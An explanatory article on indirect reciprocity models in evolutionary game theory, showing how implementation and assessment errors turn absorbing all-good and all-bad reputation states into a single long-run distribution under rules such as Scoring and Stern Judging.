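# How errors remove absorbing states from reputation dynamics in indirect reciprocity

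## The donation game, reputations and two kinds of error

Indirect reciprocity lets people benefit from cooperating with others they may never meet again. Someone who helps a stranger gets nothing back from that stranger but earns a good reputation, and people are more willing to help those with good reputations. Evolutionary game theorists study this with small mathematical models in which players meet in random pairs and a public record lists each player as good or bad.

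Without errors, such a record can stop changing. If everybody is good and keeps acting in ways that preserve a good reputation, the record stays the same forever. In some populations, the same happens when everybody is bad. Rare errors usually let the record change again, and the kind of error then has a large effect on what the record looks like in the long run.

### A donor, a recipient and an observer

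Suppose Ada can help Ben. Helping lowers her payoff by c and raises his by b, where b is larger than c. If she refuses, neither payoff changes. This is the donation game, with Ada as the donor and Ben as the recipient. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) sets b = 5 and c = 1. Ada is then better off by 1 if she refuses, whoever Ben is. Yet if everybody helps, a player who is donor half the time and recipient the other half earns (5 − 1)/2 = 2 per encounter on average, compared with 0 if nobody helps.

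Cleo sees what Ada does and knows Ben's reputation, and she uses both to give Ada a new reputation, good or bad. Ben's reputation stays the same, since he did nothing. Cleo tells everyone else, and they accept her verdict. Later, Dan is a donor and Ada is his recipient, and he looks at her reputation before deciding whether to help. So if Ada helps Ben, her return comes from Dan.

Modellers call this arrangement public assessment. It is a strong assumption, because it rules out any disagreement about anyone's reputation, but it makes the mathematics much simpler. As *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) points out, the share of players in good standing, written g, is then enough to describe the state of the whole population.

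Cleo follows an assessment rule, which assigns the donor a reputation based on what she saw. Ada and Dan each follow an action rule, or strategy, which determines whether a donor helps. In much of the literature, "social norm" means the two rules together, though some authors, including Santos and colleagues, use it for the assessment rule alone.

### How to judge a refusal

In a 1986 book on rights and cooperation, the economist Robert Sugden described an assessment rule based on "standing", in which a player who refuses to help loses good standing only if the recipient was in good standing. At about the same time, the biologist Richard Alexander, who coined the term indirect reciprocity, argued that moral systems rest on it. Modelling grew rapidly after Nowak and Sigmund (1998), *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, which used a simpler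 rule than standing. Each player had an integer score, which rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when the player refused. A player with threshold k helped only those whose score was at least k. In one simulation of 100 players, with about two and a half encounters each per generation, only players with k = 0 remained after 166 generations. They helped anyone whose score was not negative.

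To get results by hand, Nowak and Sigmund then reduced the scores to two levels, so that a player's reputation depended only on that player's last act as a donor. This two-level rule is called Scoring here and "image scoring" in many papers. Under Scoring, donors who refuse to help bad players get a bad reputation themselves, even though such refusals are what make a good reputation worth having. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, calls this paradoxical. For example, if Ada refuses Ben because he is bad, Cleo must mark Ada as bad too, and the next donor may refuse her.

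Sugden's standing avoids this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. Theorists sort assessment rules by how much information they need, a scheme that *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) traces to Michihiro Kandori. A first-order rule uses only the donor's act, a second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's reputation before the act. Each rule must specify a verdict for every combination of its inputs. There are two combinations at first order, which allow 4 possible rules, four at second order, which allow 16, and eight at third order, which allow 256.

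Most of the work on errors concerns four of these norms. All four assign a good reputation for helping a good recipient and a bad one for refusing. They differ in how they judge helping and refusing a bad recipient, and together they cover every possible combination of those judgments. The definitions in the table follow *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026).

| Assessment rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
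|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Scoring is the only first-order rule of the four. Shunning is the harshest, because a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever they do. Simple Standing is the most lenient, because donors can't lose a good reputation by how they treat a bad recipient. Stern Judging requires donors to help good recipients and refuse to help bad ones, so helping a bad recipient counts against the donor.

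### What donors do

If donors look only at the recipient's reputation, they have four possible strategies. AllC helps everyone and AllD helps no one. Disc, the discriminator, helps good recipients and refuses bad ones. pDisc, the "paradoxical discriminator", helps only bad recipients.

pDisc looks like a strategy that nobody would bother to model. The reason for keeping it is that "good" and "bad" start out as mere labels, and Santos and colleagues stress that the labels get their meaning from how people act on them. Take a population of pDisc players under Stern Judging in which everyone is bad. Each donor meets a bad recipient and helps, and helping a bad recipient earns a bad reputation, so everyone stays bad and everyone keeps helping. It is the ordinary cooperative population of discriminators with the two words swapped. The same symmetry reduces the 16 second-order rules to 10 that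 really differ.

A more elaborate strategy can also depend on the donor's own reputation. There are four combinations of donor and recipient reputation, with two choices in each, so there are 16 such action rules. Pairing these with the 256 third-order assessment rules gives 4,096 combinations. Sigmund remarks that most of them are nonsensical.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, searched all of these combinations for ones that sustain cooperation even when players make mistakes. Without mistakes, nobody in a population of cooperators is bad, so the half of the rule that deals with bad players is never used. Errors keep creating a few bad reputations, which a norm has to handle. Eight combinations met this condition, and Ohtsuki and Iwasa analysed them further in 2006 under the name "the leading eight".

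In all eight, donors help good recipients, whatever their own reputation. Doing so earns a good reputation, so a bad player can recover. Refusing a good recipient earns a bad reputation. A good donor refuses a bad recipient and stays good. The other three verdicts can each be good or bad, which gives eight combinations. The table lists these three verdicts and the one action that varies, following Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*.

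| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | What a bad donor does with a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | good | good | bad | helps |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | good | bad | helps |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | good | good | refuses |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuses |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuses |
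| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | good | refuses |
| L7 (Staying) | good | bad | bad | refuses |
| L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | bad | refuses |

The last column follows from the two before it. A bad donor helps a bad recipient only under L1 and L2, where helping gives the donor a good reputation and refusing leaves it bad.

L3 and L6 are the only second-order rules in the list, and both use plain Disc as their action rule. Scoring and Shunning are missing because both give a bad reputation to a good donor who refuses a bad recipient. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed in *A tale of two defectors* that, because of this, Scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once errors occur.

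The leading eight are stable in a limited sense. If everybody judges by the same rule, a few players who adopt a different action rule will do worse than the rest. Sigmund notes that this does not rule out the spread of a different assessment rule.

### The two errors

In the models, an encounter can go wrong at two points.

Ada may mean to help Ben but fail. This is an implementation error, which some papers call an execution error, and its probability is e1. If a strategy prescribes help with probability p, the donor helps with probability (1 − e1)p.

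Or Cleo may give Ada the wrong reputation. This is an assessment error, with probability e2. Let R be the probability of a good reputation that the rule prescribes for what happened, which is 1 or 0 for every rule in the tables. The probability that Ada really ends up good is then

(1 − e2)R + e2(1 − R).

The first term covers the cases where Cleo applies the rule correctly, and the second covers the cases where she reverses its verdict. Glynatsi and colleagues call the result the effective assessment rule. Santos and colleagues write the same expression as (1 − 2e2)R + e2. With e2 = 0.01, a donor who deserves a good reputation gets one with probability 0.99, and a donor who doesn't deserve one gets it with probability 0.01. No verdict is certain, whatever the donor did. At e2 = 1/2 the verdict would be a coin toss, so modellers keep e2 below that.

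The two errors combine. Let G_G be the probability that a donor comes out good after meeting a good recipient, and G_B the same probability after meeting a bad one. Suppose Ada is a discriminator, the rule is Stern Judging, and the error rates are the ones Santos and colleagues mostly use, e1 = 0.08 and e2 = 0.01. When she meets a good recipient she can become good in two ways. Either her help succeeds and Cleo judges it correctly, or her help fails and Cleo wrongly approves:

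G_G = (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1·e2 = 0.9108 + 0.0008 = 0.9116.

When Ada meets a bad recipient, she intends to refuse and always succeeds, so only Cleo's error matters and G_B = 1 − e2 = 0.99. Ada is therefore slightly more likely to be judged good after meeting a bad player than after meeting a good one. Under Scoring, G_G is the same, but G_B falls to 0.01.

The assumption that a refusal never goes wrong is a modelling choice. The usual defence is that helping requires something the donor may turn out to lack, such as money, time or energy, while refusing requires nothing. Santos and colleagues call the convention common practice and add that their results also hold if defectors sometimes help by accident. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) still defines both errors this way. Under this convention, a population of AllD players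 never helps, however large e1 is.

Misperceiving a reputation is a separate error from e1 and e2, and Santos and colleagues give it its own probability. If Ada is a discriminator and thinks Ben is bad when he is good, she refuses him, which looks from outside exactly like an implementation error. If she thinks he is good when he is bad, she helps someone she would otherwise have refused. Misperception can therefore cause either refusal or help, whereas e1 can only cause refusal. If x is the probability of misperception, a discriminator helps good recipients with probability 1 − x and bad ones with probability x, leaving e1 aside. Misperception doesn't affect how AllC and AllD behave, because they ignore reputations. Cleo can misperceive Ben's reputation too, and then she judges Ada by the wrong half of the rule.

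Observers can also misread the act itself. Glynatsi and colleagues include the case where a refusal is mistaken for help, perhaps because the donor has an interest in making it look like help. Misreading an act has a narrower effect than an assessment error. Under Simple Standing, a donor who meets a bad recipient earns a good reputation by either helping or refusing, so misreading the act changes nothing. An assessment error, which occurs with probability e2, gives that donor a bad reputation instead.

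### Where a random process ends up

Errors make the reputation record change at random, and three terms from probability theory help describe its long-run behavior. A Markov chain is a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves once it enters. A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities for the states that stays the same after another step of the process.

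Suppose Ada's reputation is either good or bad. Each time she acts as a donor, a good reputation turns bad with probability 0.1, and a bad one turns good with probability 0.3. In the long run the moves in the two directions must balance, so the share of time she is good, times 0.1, equals the share of time she is bad, times 0.3. She is therefore good three quarters of the time, whatever her starting reputation. The influence of that starting reputation is multiplied by 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6 with each turn as donor, and after ten turns less than one per cent of it remains.

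If we change the 0.3 to zero, bad becomes an absorbing state, and Ada will eventually enter it and stay there. The chain still has only one stationary distribution, which puts all its weight on bad. If we also change the 0.1 to zero, both states are absorbing. Ada then keeps her initial reputation, and every mixture of the two states is stationary, so the chain alone does not determine her long-run reputation.

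If the two probabilities are very small but not zero, say 0.001 and 0.003, she is still good three quarters of the time in the long run, as in the first case, because that share depends on the ratio of the probabilities and not on their size. The influence of her starting reputation also still disappears eventually, but more slowly. It is multiplied by 0.996 each turn, so it takes about 173 turns to halve.

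A population works the same way with more states. If all N players use the same strategy, the state is the number h of good players, from 0 to N. At each step chance picks one donor and one recipient, so h changes by one at most. For h to rise, the donor has to be bad and come out good, which happens with probability

(N − h)/N × [ h/(N − 1) × G_G + (N − h − 1)/(N − 1) × G_B ].

The first factor is the chance of picking a bad donor. The bracket averages over the donor's possible recipients, of whom h are good and N − h − 1 bad. For h to fall, a good donor has to come out bad, with probability

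h/N × [ (h − 1)/(N − 1) × (1 − G_G) + (N − h)/(N − 1) × (1 − G_B) ].

If the population has two strategies, the chain must track the number of good players of each separately, so it has more states. For example, 50 players split evenly between two strategies have 26 × 26 = 676 possible states. Santos and colleagues compute the stationary distribution of such chains numerically. Glynatsi and colleagues instead assume an infinitely large population, so that random fluctuations average out and an equation describes how the share g approaches a long-run value g*.

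Either way, the assessment rule, the strategies and the two error rates determine all the probabilities. The remaining questions are how many players the record lists as good after a long time, and whether that number still depends on who was good at the start.

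## Which reputation states are absorbing, and which errors open them

In a population with one strategy and public reputations, the starting reputations can have a permanent effect only if the population can reach an absorbing state, meaning one it cannot leave. The transition probabilities of Santos and colleagues, for a population with h good players out of N, show which values of h can be absorbing.

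When everyone is good (h = N), every recipient is good, so the donor is judged bad with probability 1 − G_G. This state is therefore absorbing exactly when G_G = 1. If G_G is even slightly lower, a donor will eventually be judged bad. When everyone is bad (h = 0), every recipient is bad, so the donor is judged good with probability G_B, and the state is absorbing exactly when G_B = 0. Neither condition depends on population size.

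A mixed record can't be absorbing if there are at least three players. Suppose two players are good and a third is bad. If the two good players meet, the record is certain to stay the same only if G_G = 1. If the bad player meets one of the good ones, it is certain to stay the same only if G_G = 0. Either meeting can happen, and G_G can't have both values, so the record can change. The same conflict arises over G_B if two players are bad and a third is good. So only the all-good and all-bad records need checking.

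An error opens the all-good state if it lowers G_G below 1, and the all-bad state if it raises G_B above 0. An error that changes neither number leaves both states absorbing, however often it occurs.

### Sixteen populations without errors

If nobody makes mistakes, the strategy and the assessment rule determine G_G and G_B, and each is 0 or 1. For example, if Ada plays AllC under Stern Judging, she becomes good when she helps a good recipient, so G_G = 1, and bad when she helps a bad recipient, so G_B = 0. Applying the model in this way to every strategy and rule gives the pairs (G_G, G_B) below. These pairs assume all error rates are zero, whereas Santos and colleagues keep errors in their main results.

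| Strategy | Scoring | Shunning | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| AllD | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Disc | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| pDisc | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Each of the four possible pairs turns up four times.

With (1, 1), every donor becomes good, whoever the recipient is. This is the case for discriminators under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, because under both rules a donor who refuses a bad player becomes good. Once everyone who started out bad has acted as a donor, the whole population is good and stays that way, so all-good is the only absorbing state. With 50 players who all start out bad, this takes about 225 encounters on average, because some players are randomly picked as donors several times before others are picked once.

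With (0, 0), every donor becomes bad, so all-bad is the only absorbing state. AllD has this pair under Scoring and Shunning, and pDisc has it under Stern Judging. The pair describes only how the labels change. How much people help also depends on the strategy, so in the all-bad state pDisc players all help one another, while AllD players help no one.

With (0, 1), the donor always gets the opposite of the recipient's reputation. This happens with AllD under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, where a defector becomes good after refusing to help a bad player and bad after refusing to help a good one. If most players are good, most donors become bad, and the reverse happens if most are bad, so the number of good players keeps fluctuating around half the population. A population that starts all good or all bad leaves that state at the first encounter and can't return, because the last good player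 could become bad only by meeting another good player. Although nobody ever helps, an average of 25 players out of 50 are good, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, because upward and downward moves balance there.

In the remaining case, (1, 0), the donor takes on the recipient's reputation, so the all-good and all-bad states are both absorbing. This case includes Disc under Scoring and Shunning, and AllC under Shunning and Stern Judging. For example, a discriminator under Scoring becomes good by helping a good player and bad by refusing a bad one. An AllC player under Stern Judging helps both and is judged the same way. Reputations therefore change in the same way in these two populations, but in the all-bad state discriminators refuse everyone while AllC players help everyone.

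### Copying is a fair random walk

In the copying case, the number of good players rises when a bad donor meets a good recipient. It falls when a good donor meets a bad recipient. Both events have the same probability,

h(N − h) / [N(N − 1)],

so the expected number of good players never changes. This is enough to find the chance of each ending. The walk eventually reaches 0 or N. If it reaches N with probability P, the expected number of good players at the end is N × P, and this has to equal the number at the start. So all-good is reached with probability equal to the initial share of good players. If 30 of 50 players are good at the start, the population ends up all-good with probability 0.6 and all-bad with probability 0.4.

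A single bad reputation can then spread to the whole population. If 49 of 50 players are good and nobody makes another mistake, everyone ends up bad with probability 1/50. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, the same discriminators would always return to all-good.

Probability theorists call this process the voter model. *On the stationary distribution of the noisy voter model* (Pymar and Rivera, 2021) describes a version in which, at each step, a randomly chosen voter adopts another voter's opinion. The donor corresponds to the voter who adopts the opinion, and the recipient to the voter who already holds it. Without noise, the voters always end up agreeing, and the opinion they settle on depends on chance and on the starting opinions.

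*Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model* (Kazakevičius and Kononovicius, 2025) derives a formula for large populations that gives the expected time to reach agreement from an initial share x as −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). In the reputation chain, one unit of that time is N(N − 1) encounters. For 50 players split evenly, the formula gives about 1,700 encounters, and an exact calculation for the finite chain gives 1,674. By then, each player will have been a donor about 33 times.

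Without errors, only the four copying populations of the sixteen have a long-run record that depends on where they started. The other twelve each have a single long-run outcome: four become all good, four become all bad, and four fluctuate forever. Errors make the copying populations' outcome independent of the start, and they also change the outcomes of the other twelve.

### All-bad among the leading eight

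In the leading eight, the donor's own reputation can matter too, so Glynatsi and colleagues use four probabilities instead of two, one for each combination of donor and recipient reputation. Only two of them matter at the ends of the chain, the one for two good players at all-good and the one for two bad players at all-bad.

All-good is absorbing under all eight norms, because a good donor helps a good recipient and stays good. All-bad is absorbing only under L7 and L8, where a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever the donor does. Under L1 to L6, a bad donor who follows the action rule in this situation becomes good.

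Without errors, though, a population using L7 or L8 can be all-bad only if it starts that way. A good donor stays good after helping a good player or refusing a bad one, so the number of good players never drops. A bad donor who meets a good player helps and becomes good, so a single good player is enough to bring the whole population to all-good. In a copying population of 50, where all-bad is also absorbing, one good player has only a 1 in 50 chance of doing that.

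### When donors fail to help

When implementation errors are the only errors (e2 = 0), G_G falls from 1 to 1 − e1 for AllC and Disc, because refusing a good recipient gives the donor a bad reputation under all four assessment rules.

With implementation error, someone in an all-good population eventually fails to help and gets a bad reputation. The all-good state therefore stops being absorbing in every population where it was absorbing without the error, including populations that follow the leading eight.

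The all-bad state is harder to open. Discriminators and AllD players intend to refuse bad recipients, so this error does not affect their actions in an all-bad population, and under Scoring and Shunning G_B stays at 0 for them. AllC and pDisc players try to help bad recipients and sometimes fail, but failing improves their reputation only if the rule assigns a good reputation for refusing a bad recipient. Stern Judging does this, so G_B rises from 0 to e1. Under Shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whether they help or refuse, so G_B stays at 0.

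So implementation error opens both ends for AllC under Stern Judging, and only one end for the other three copying populations. In those three, the walk is no longer fair. With G_G = 1 − e1 and G_B = 0, each encounter multiplies the expected number of good players by

1 − e1/N.

With e1 = 0.08 and N = 50, the factor is 0.9984, and the expected number of good individuals halves about every 433 encounters. The decline continues until nobody is good. A lower error rate slows the decline but doesn't prevent this outcome. Even if discriminators under Scoring start with a perfect record and e1 is one in a million, they are still certain to all become bad eventually.

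This population has a unique stationary distribution, with all its weight on the all-bad state. Implementation error leads the population to this absorbing state from any starting reputations, so they no longer affect the long-run outcome.

Under L7 and L8, all-bad remains absorbing despite implementation errors, and a population that starts in any other state still can't reach it. When only one good player is left, that player meets only bad recipients, refuses to help them, and stays good. The chain therefore has two separate parts, all-bad and all the other states together. A population that starts with at least one good player will have a mixture of reputations that implementation errors keep disturbing.

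### Other mistakes about the act or the recipient

The usual models exclude accidental help, in which a donor who means to refuse helps by mistake. For discriminators under Scoring, this error has the opposite effect to the one above. In an all-good population, nobody means to refuse, so the error never happens and the all-good state remains absorbing. In an all-bad population, a donor who helps by accident becomes good, so the all-bad state is no longer absorbing. If this is the only error, the population ends up all-good with certainty.

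The same donors, judged by the same rule, can thus end at opposite extremes depending on which kind of error they make. If they make both kinds, neither extreme is absorbing. The convention that donors never help when they intend to refuse therefore matters a great deal for Scoring when observers make no mistakes.

Under Shunning, an accidental act cannot give anyone a good reputation in the all-bad state, because a donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whether they help or refuse. Under L7 and L8, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient also stays bad after either action.

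An observer who misreads the act has the same effect on reputations as a donor who slips. If Cleo mistakes Ada's refusal for help, or her help for a refusal, Ada gets the reputation she would have got for the act Cleo thought she saw. Under Shunning, misreading the act in an all-bad population changes no one's reputation.

The donor and the observer can also each mistake the recipient's reputation, independently and with probability x. In an all-bad population of discriminators under Scoring, the donor helps whenever she wrongly believes the recipient is good, so G_B = x. Under Shunning, the observer must also wrongly believe the recipient is good, or she will condemn the help, so G_B = x². With x = 0.01, a donor leaves the all-bad state once in 100 encounters under Scoring and once in 10,000 under Shunning.

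Under Shunning, an AllD population in which everyone has a bad reputation stays that way even if observers sometimes think a recipient is good, because refusing to help a good recipient also earns a bad reputation.

The next table applies these formulas to one kind of mistake at a time, with the others set to zero. It covers the four strategies and four assessment rules from the first table.

| The only mistake | Where all-good is still absorbing | Where all-bad is still absorbing |
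|---|---|---|
| None | AllC and Disc under all four rules | All four strategies under Shunning; Disc and AllD under Scoring; AllC and pDisc under Stern Judging |
| Donor fails to help, or observer takes help for a refusal | Nowhere | All four strategies under Shunning; Disc and AllD under Scoring |
| Donor helps by accident, or observer takes a refusal for help | AllC and Disc under all four rules | All four strategies under Shunning; AllC and pDisc under Stern Judging |
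| Donor or observer mistakes the recipient's reputation | AllC under Scoring and Simple Standing | AllD under Scoring and Shunning |
| Observer assigns the opposite of the prescribed reputation | Nowhere | Nowhere |

### Why assessment error opens every state

The last row holds because an assessment error can reverse any verdict. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, give bounds for both kinds of error. The probability of helping can still be exactly zero under implementation error, since it lies between 0 and 1 − e1. With assessment error, the probability that a donor gets a good reputation lies between e2 and 1 − e2, whatever the donor did and whatever the rule prescribes.

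G_G is then at most 1 − e2, which is below 1, and G_B is at least e2, which is above 0. Neither the all-good state nor the all-bad state is therefore absorbing under any strategy or assessment rule, including the leading eight.

To write out all sixteen cases with both errors, it helps to borrow an abbreviation from Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*:

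ε = (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1·e2.

Under all four rules, AllC and Disc have the G_G already worked out for discriminators under Stern Judging. For AllD and pDisc, G_G = e2. The other probability, G_B, depends on the rule and on how the donor intends to treat a bad recipient.

| Assessment rule | G_B if the donor means to help bad recipients (AllC, pDisc) | G_B if the donor refuses bad recipients (AllD, Disc) |
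|---|---|---|
| Scoring | ε | e2 |
| Shunning | e2 | e2 |
| Simple Standing | 1 − e2 | 1 − e2 |
| Stern Judging | 1 − ε | 1 − e2 |

Errors move every entry that was exactly 0 or 1 without them to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If e2 = 0, the entries equal to e2 are zero again, so implementation error alone can't make them positive.

Recent models treat assessment and implementation errors differently in their assumptions. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* requires a positive assessment error but allows the implementation error to be zero. Glynatsi and colleagues state that a positive assessment error alone makes the record's long-run behavior independent of the initial reputations, and they add implementation errors only later. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* likewise assumes that the long-run share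 of good players is unique and does not depend on the starting state.

The result holds only if every update is subject to error. Morsky and colleagues use a version of Staying in which a donor who meets a bad recipient gets no new verdict, so assessment errors have nothing to reverse and the all-bad state remains absorbing.

### From open states to one long-run distribution

If assessment errors allow the number of good players to leave both 0 and N, that number can rise from every state below N and fall from every state above 0. The chain can therefore reach any state from any other, which makes it irreducible. A finite irreducible chain has exactly one stationary distribution, and this is easy to see for reputations because the number of good players changes by at most one per step.

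Write π(h) for the long-run probability of having h good players. Now draw a line between h and h + 1. If the distribution is stationary, the total probability on each side of the line stays constant. The only way across is a single step, so the upward and downward crossings have to balance:

π(h) × (chance of a rise at h) = π(h + 1) × (chance of a fall at h + 1).

Both chances are positive, so this equation fixes the ratio of π(h + 1) to π(h). The N ratios, together with the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, uniquely determine all N + 1 probabilities.

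The argument fails for copying without errors because h cannot rise from 0 or fall from N. The equations then require π(h) to be zero for every mixed state, but any division of the probability between all-good and all-bad is stationary.

A chain with a unique stationary distribution can still cycle periodically through its states. Assessment errors rule this out because the donor may be assigned the same reputation as before, which leaves the chain in the same state for a step. The state probabilities therefore approach the stationary distribution from any starting state. Pymar and Rivera apply the same two observations to voters who occasionally pick an opinion at random.

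The argument also covers populations with several strategies, where the state can be a full list of who is good and who is bad. One list can change into any other if each player whose reputation needs to change acts as the donor once, in turn, and gets the required verdict. Each of these verdicts has probability at least e2, whatever the strategy, the recipient or the assessment rule. The whole sequence may be extremely unlikely, but irreducibility only requires that it be possible. If everyone keeps private opinions instead, the state is a table with an entry for each ordered pair of players, and any absorbing states are patterns in that table. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a table of this kind.

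For infinitely large populations, Murase and Hilbe also derive a unique resting point from what happens at the two extremes. The share of good players changes at a rate that is a quadratic function of that share. With assessment errors, the rate is positive when nobody is good and negative when everybody is. A quadratic that is positive at one end and negative at the other crosses zero exactly once in between, so the share moves towards a single resting point from either side.

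That argument is for a population with one action rule. Morsky and colleagues extended the result to mixtures of AllC, AllD and Disc, for the four assessment rules compared here and for Staying. Earlier work had found the resting points and used them to calculate payoffs, assuming that reputations converge to them. Morsky and colleagues call this "a crucial but previously unconfirmed assumption". They proved that when both error rates are above zero and below one half, the resting points are stable and each of the four rules has only one.

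### A population of three

A population of three is small enough to work out completely. If the donor in the copying case gets the opposite of the recipient's reputation with probability 0.01, then G_G = 0.99 and G_B = 0.01. Different errors can produce these values. Discriminators under Scoring have them if e1 = 0 and e2 = 0.01, and AllC players under Stern Judging have them if e1 = 0.01 and e2 = 0.

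If all three players are bad, the next donor comes out good with probability 0.01. If one is good, the number of good players falls when the good player is the donor, with probability 1/3, and correctly inherits a bad reputation, with probability 0.99. The chance of a fall is therefore 0.33. For a rise, one of the two bad players must be the donor. That donor is equally likely to meet the good player or the other bad one, so the chance of a rise is

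2/3 × (1/2 × 0.99 + 1/2 × 0.01) = 1/3.

The other two states are mirror images of these. The balance equations then give

π(1)/π(0) = 0.01/0.33 ≈ 0.03,

π(2)/π(1) = 1,

π(3)/π(2) = 0.33/0.01 = 33.

Scaled to add up to 1, the four probabilities are about 0.485, 0.015, 0.015 and 0.485. The all-good and all-bad states are no longer absorbing, but the population still spends 97% of its time in them. It stays at all-good for 100 encounters on average before somebody gets a bad reputation, and then it usually returns to all-good before reaching all-bad. Getting from all-good to all-bad takes 308 encounters on average, and so does getting back.

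Lowering the flip probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the time between all-good and all-bad to about 30,000 encounters, but it barely changes the long-run shares, which are just under one half for each state. At a flip probability of exactly zero, the shares can be completely different. If two of the three players are good at the start, the population ends up all-good with probability 2/3. With any positive flip probability, the long-run share of time at all-good is at most 1/2, wherever the population started. An observer who watched for only a few hundred encounters couldn't tell a population with a flip probability of 0.0001 from one without errors.

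Kazakevičius and Kononovicius give a general form for this distribution, the beta-binomial. In the reputation model, both of its shape parameters equal (N − 1)f/(1 − 2f), where f is the flip probability. For N = 3 and f = 0.01 this is about 0.02. When the value is below 1, having all good players or none is more likely than an even split. At f = 0.01, the value reaches 1 when N = 99, and every number of good players from 0 to 99 is equally likely. In larger populations an even split is the most likely state. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of this kind, describes switching between near-agreement on one opinion and near-agreement on the other as a finite-size effect that disappears in infinite populations.

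The even balance between the ends requires the two flip probabilities to be equal. With the error rates of Santos and colleagues, e1 = 0.08 and e2 = 0.01, discriminators under Scoring have G_G = 0.9116 and G_B = 0.01. A player is then almost nine times as likely to lose a good reputation at all-good as to gain one at all-bad. The second row of the table shows the result for three players. The last row is for discriminators under Stern Judging with e1 = 0 and e2 = 0.01, which gives G_G = G_B = 0.99. All three rows are calculations from the model.

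| Population of three | None good | One good | Two good | All good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, both flip probabilities 0.01 | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| Disc under Scoring, e1 = 0.08, e2 = 0.01 | 0.873 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.078 |
| Disc under Stern Judging, e1 = 0, e2 = 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 0.029 | 0.970 |

Under Scoring, assessment errors do open the all-bad state, yet the population still spends 87% of its time there.

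Under Stern Judging, each donor becomes good with probability 0.99, whoever the recipient is. In the long run the players' reputations are therefore independent, and all three are good with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97. All three are bad only one time in a million. For discriminators under Scoring, in the first row, the assessment error is also 0.01, but all-good and all-bad are equally common. The outcomes differ because a player who wrongly gets a bad reputation under Stern Judging will almost certainly lose it at their next turn as donor. Under Scoring, a discriminator's next reputation depends on whom they meet, and the more bad reputations there are, the more likely it is to be bad.

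## The share of good reputations under each assessment rule

The large-population equation for the share of good players, g, follows from what happens in a single encounter. Measure time so that each player acts as a donor once per unit of time on average. A donor meets a good recipient with probability g and a bad one with probability 1 − g, so the donor's new reputation is good with probability g·G_G + (1 − g)·G_B. It replaces an old reputation that was good with probability g. The share therefore changes at the rate

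dg/dt = g·G_G + (1 − g)·G_B − g.

Setting this rate to zero gives the long-run share:

g* = G_B / (1 − G_G + G_B).

Equivalently, the ratio of good players to bad ones settles at G_B/(1 − G_G).

The gap between g and g* shrinks exponentially, at the rate 1 − G_G + G_B. This rate is positive unless G_G = 1 and G_B = 0, which is the copying case without errors.

The formula also holds for small populations, as an average. If h of N players are good, the expected change in h after one encounter is [h·G_G + (N − h)·G_B − h]/N, the same expression as in the large-population equation. The long-run average share is therefore exactly g* for any N, although a small population may spend little time near its average. For example, the three discriminators under Scoring have an average share of 0.102, the same as an infinite population of them, even though all three were bad 87% of the time.

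### The four rules compared

With e1 = 0.08 and e2 = 0.01, discriminators have G_G = 0.9116 under all four rules. Under Scoring and Shunning, G_B is 0.01, and

g* = 0.01 / (0.0884 + 0.01) ≈ 0.102.

Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, G_B is 0.99, and

g* = 0.99 / (0.0884 + 0.99) ≈ 0.918.

Both calculations assume the same players and error rates, so the ninefold difference comes entirely from how observers judge a donor who refuses to help a bad player. The next table gives g* for all four strategies at these error rates.

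| Strategy | Scoring | Shunning | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| AllD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Disc | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| pDisc | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Twelve of these values are close to those the same population would reach without errors, with nearly all reputations good, nearly all bad, or about half good. The other four are for the copying populations, where the error-free outcome depends on where the population starts. Under Stern Judging, the share of good reputations among AllC players settles at exactly one half whatever the error rates, because they lose a good reputation and gain one with the same probability, 1 − ε.

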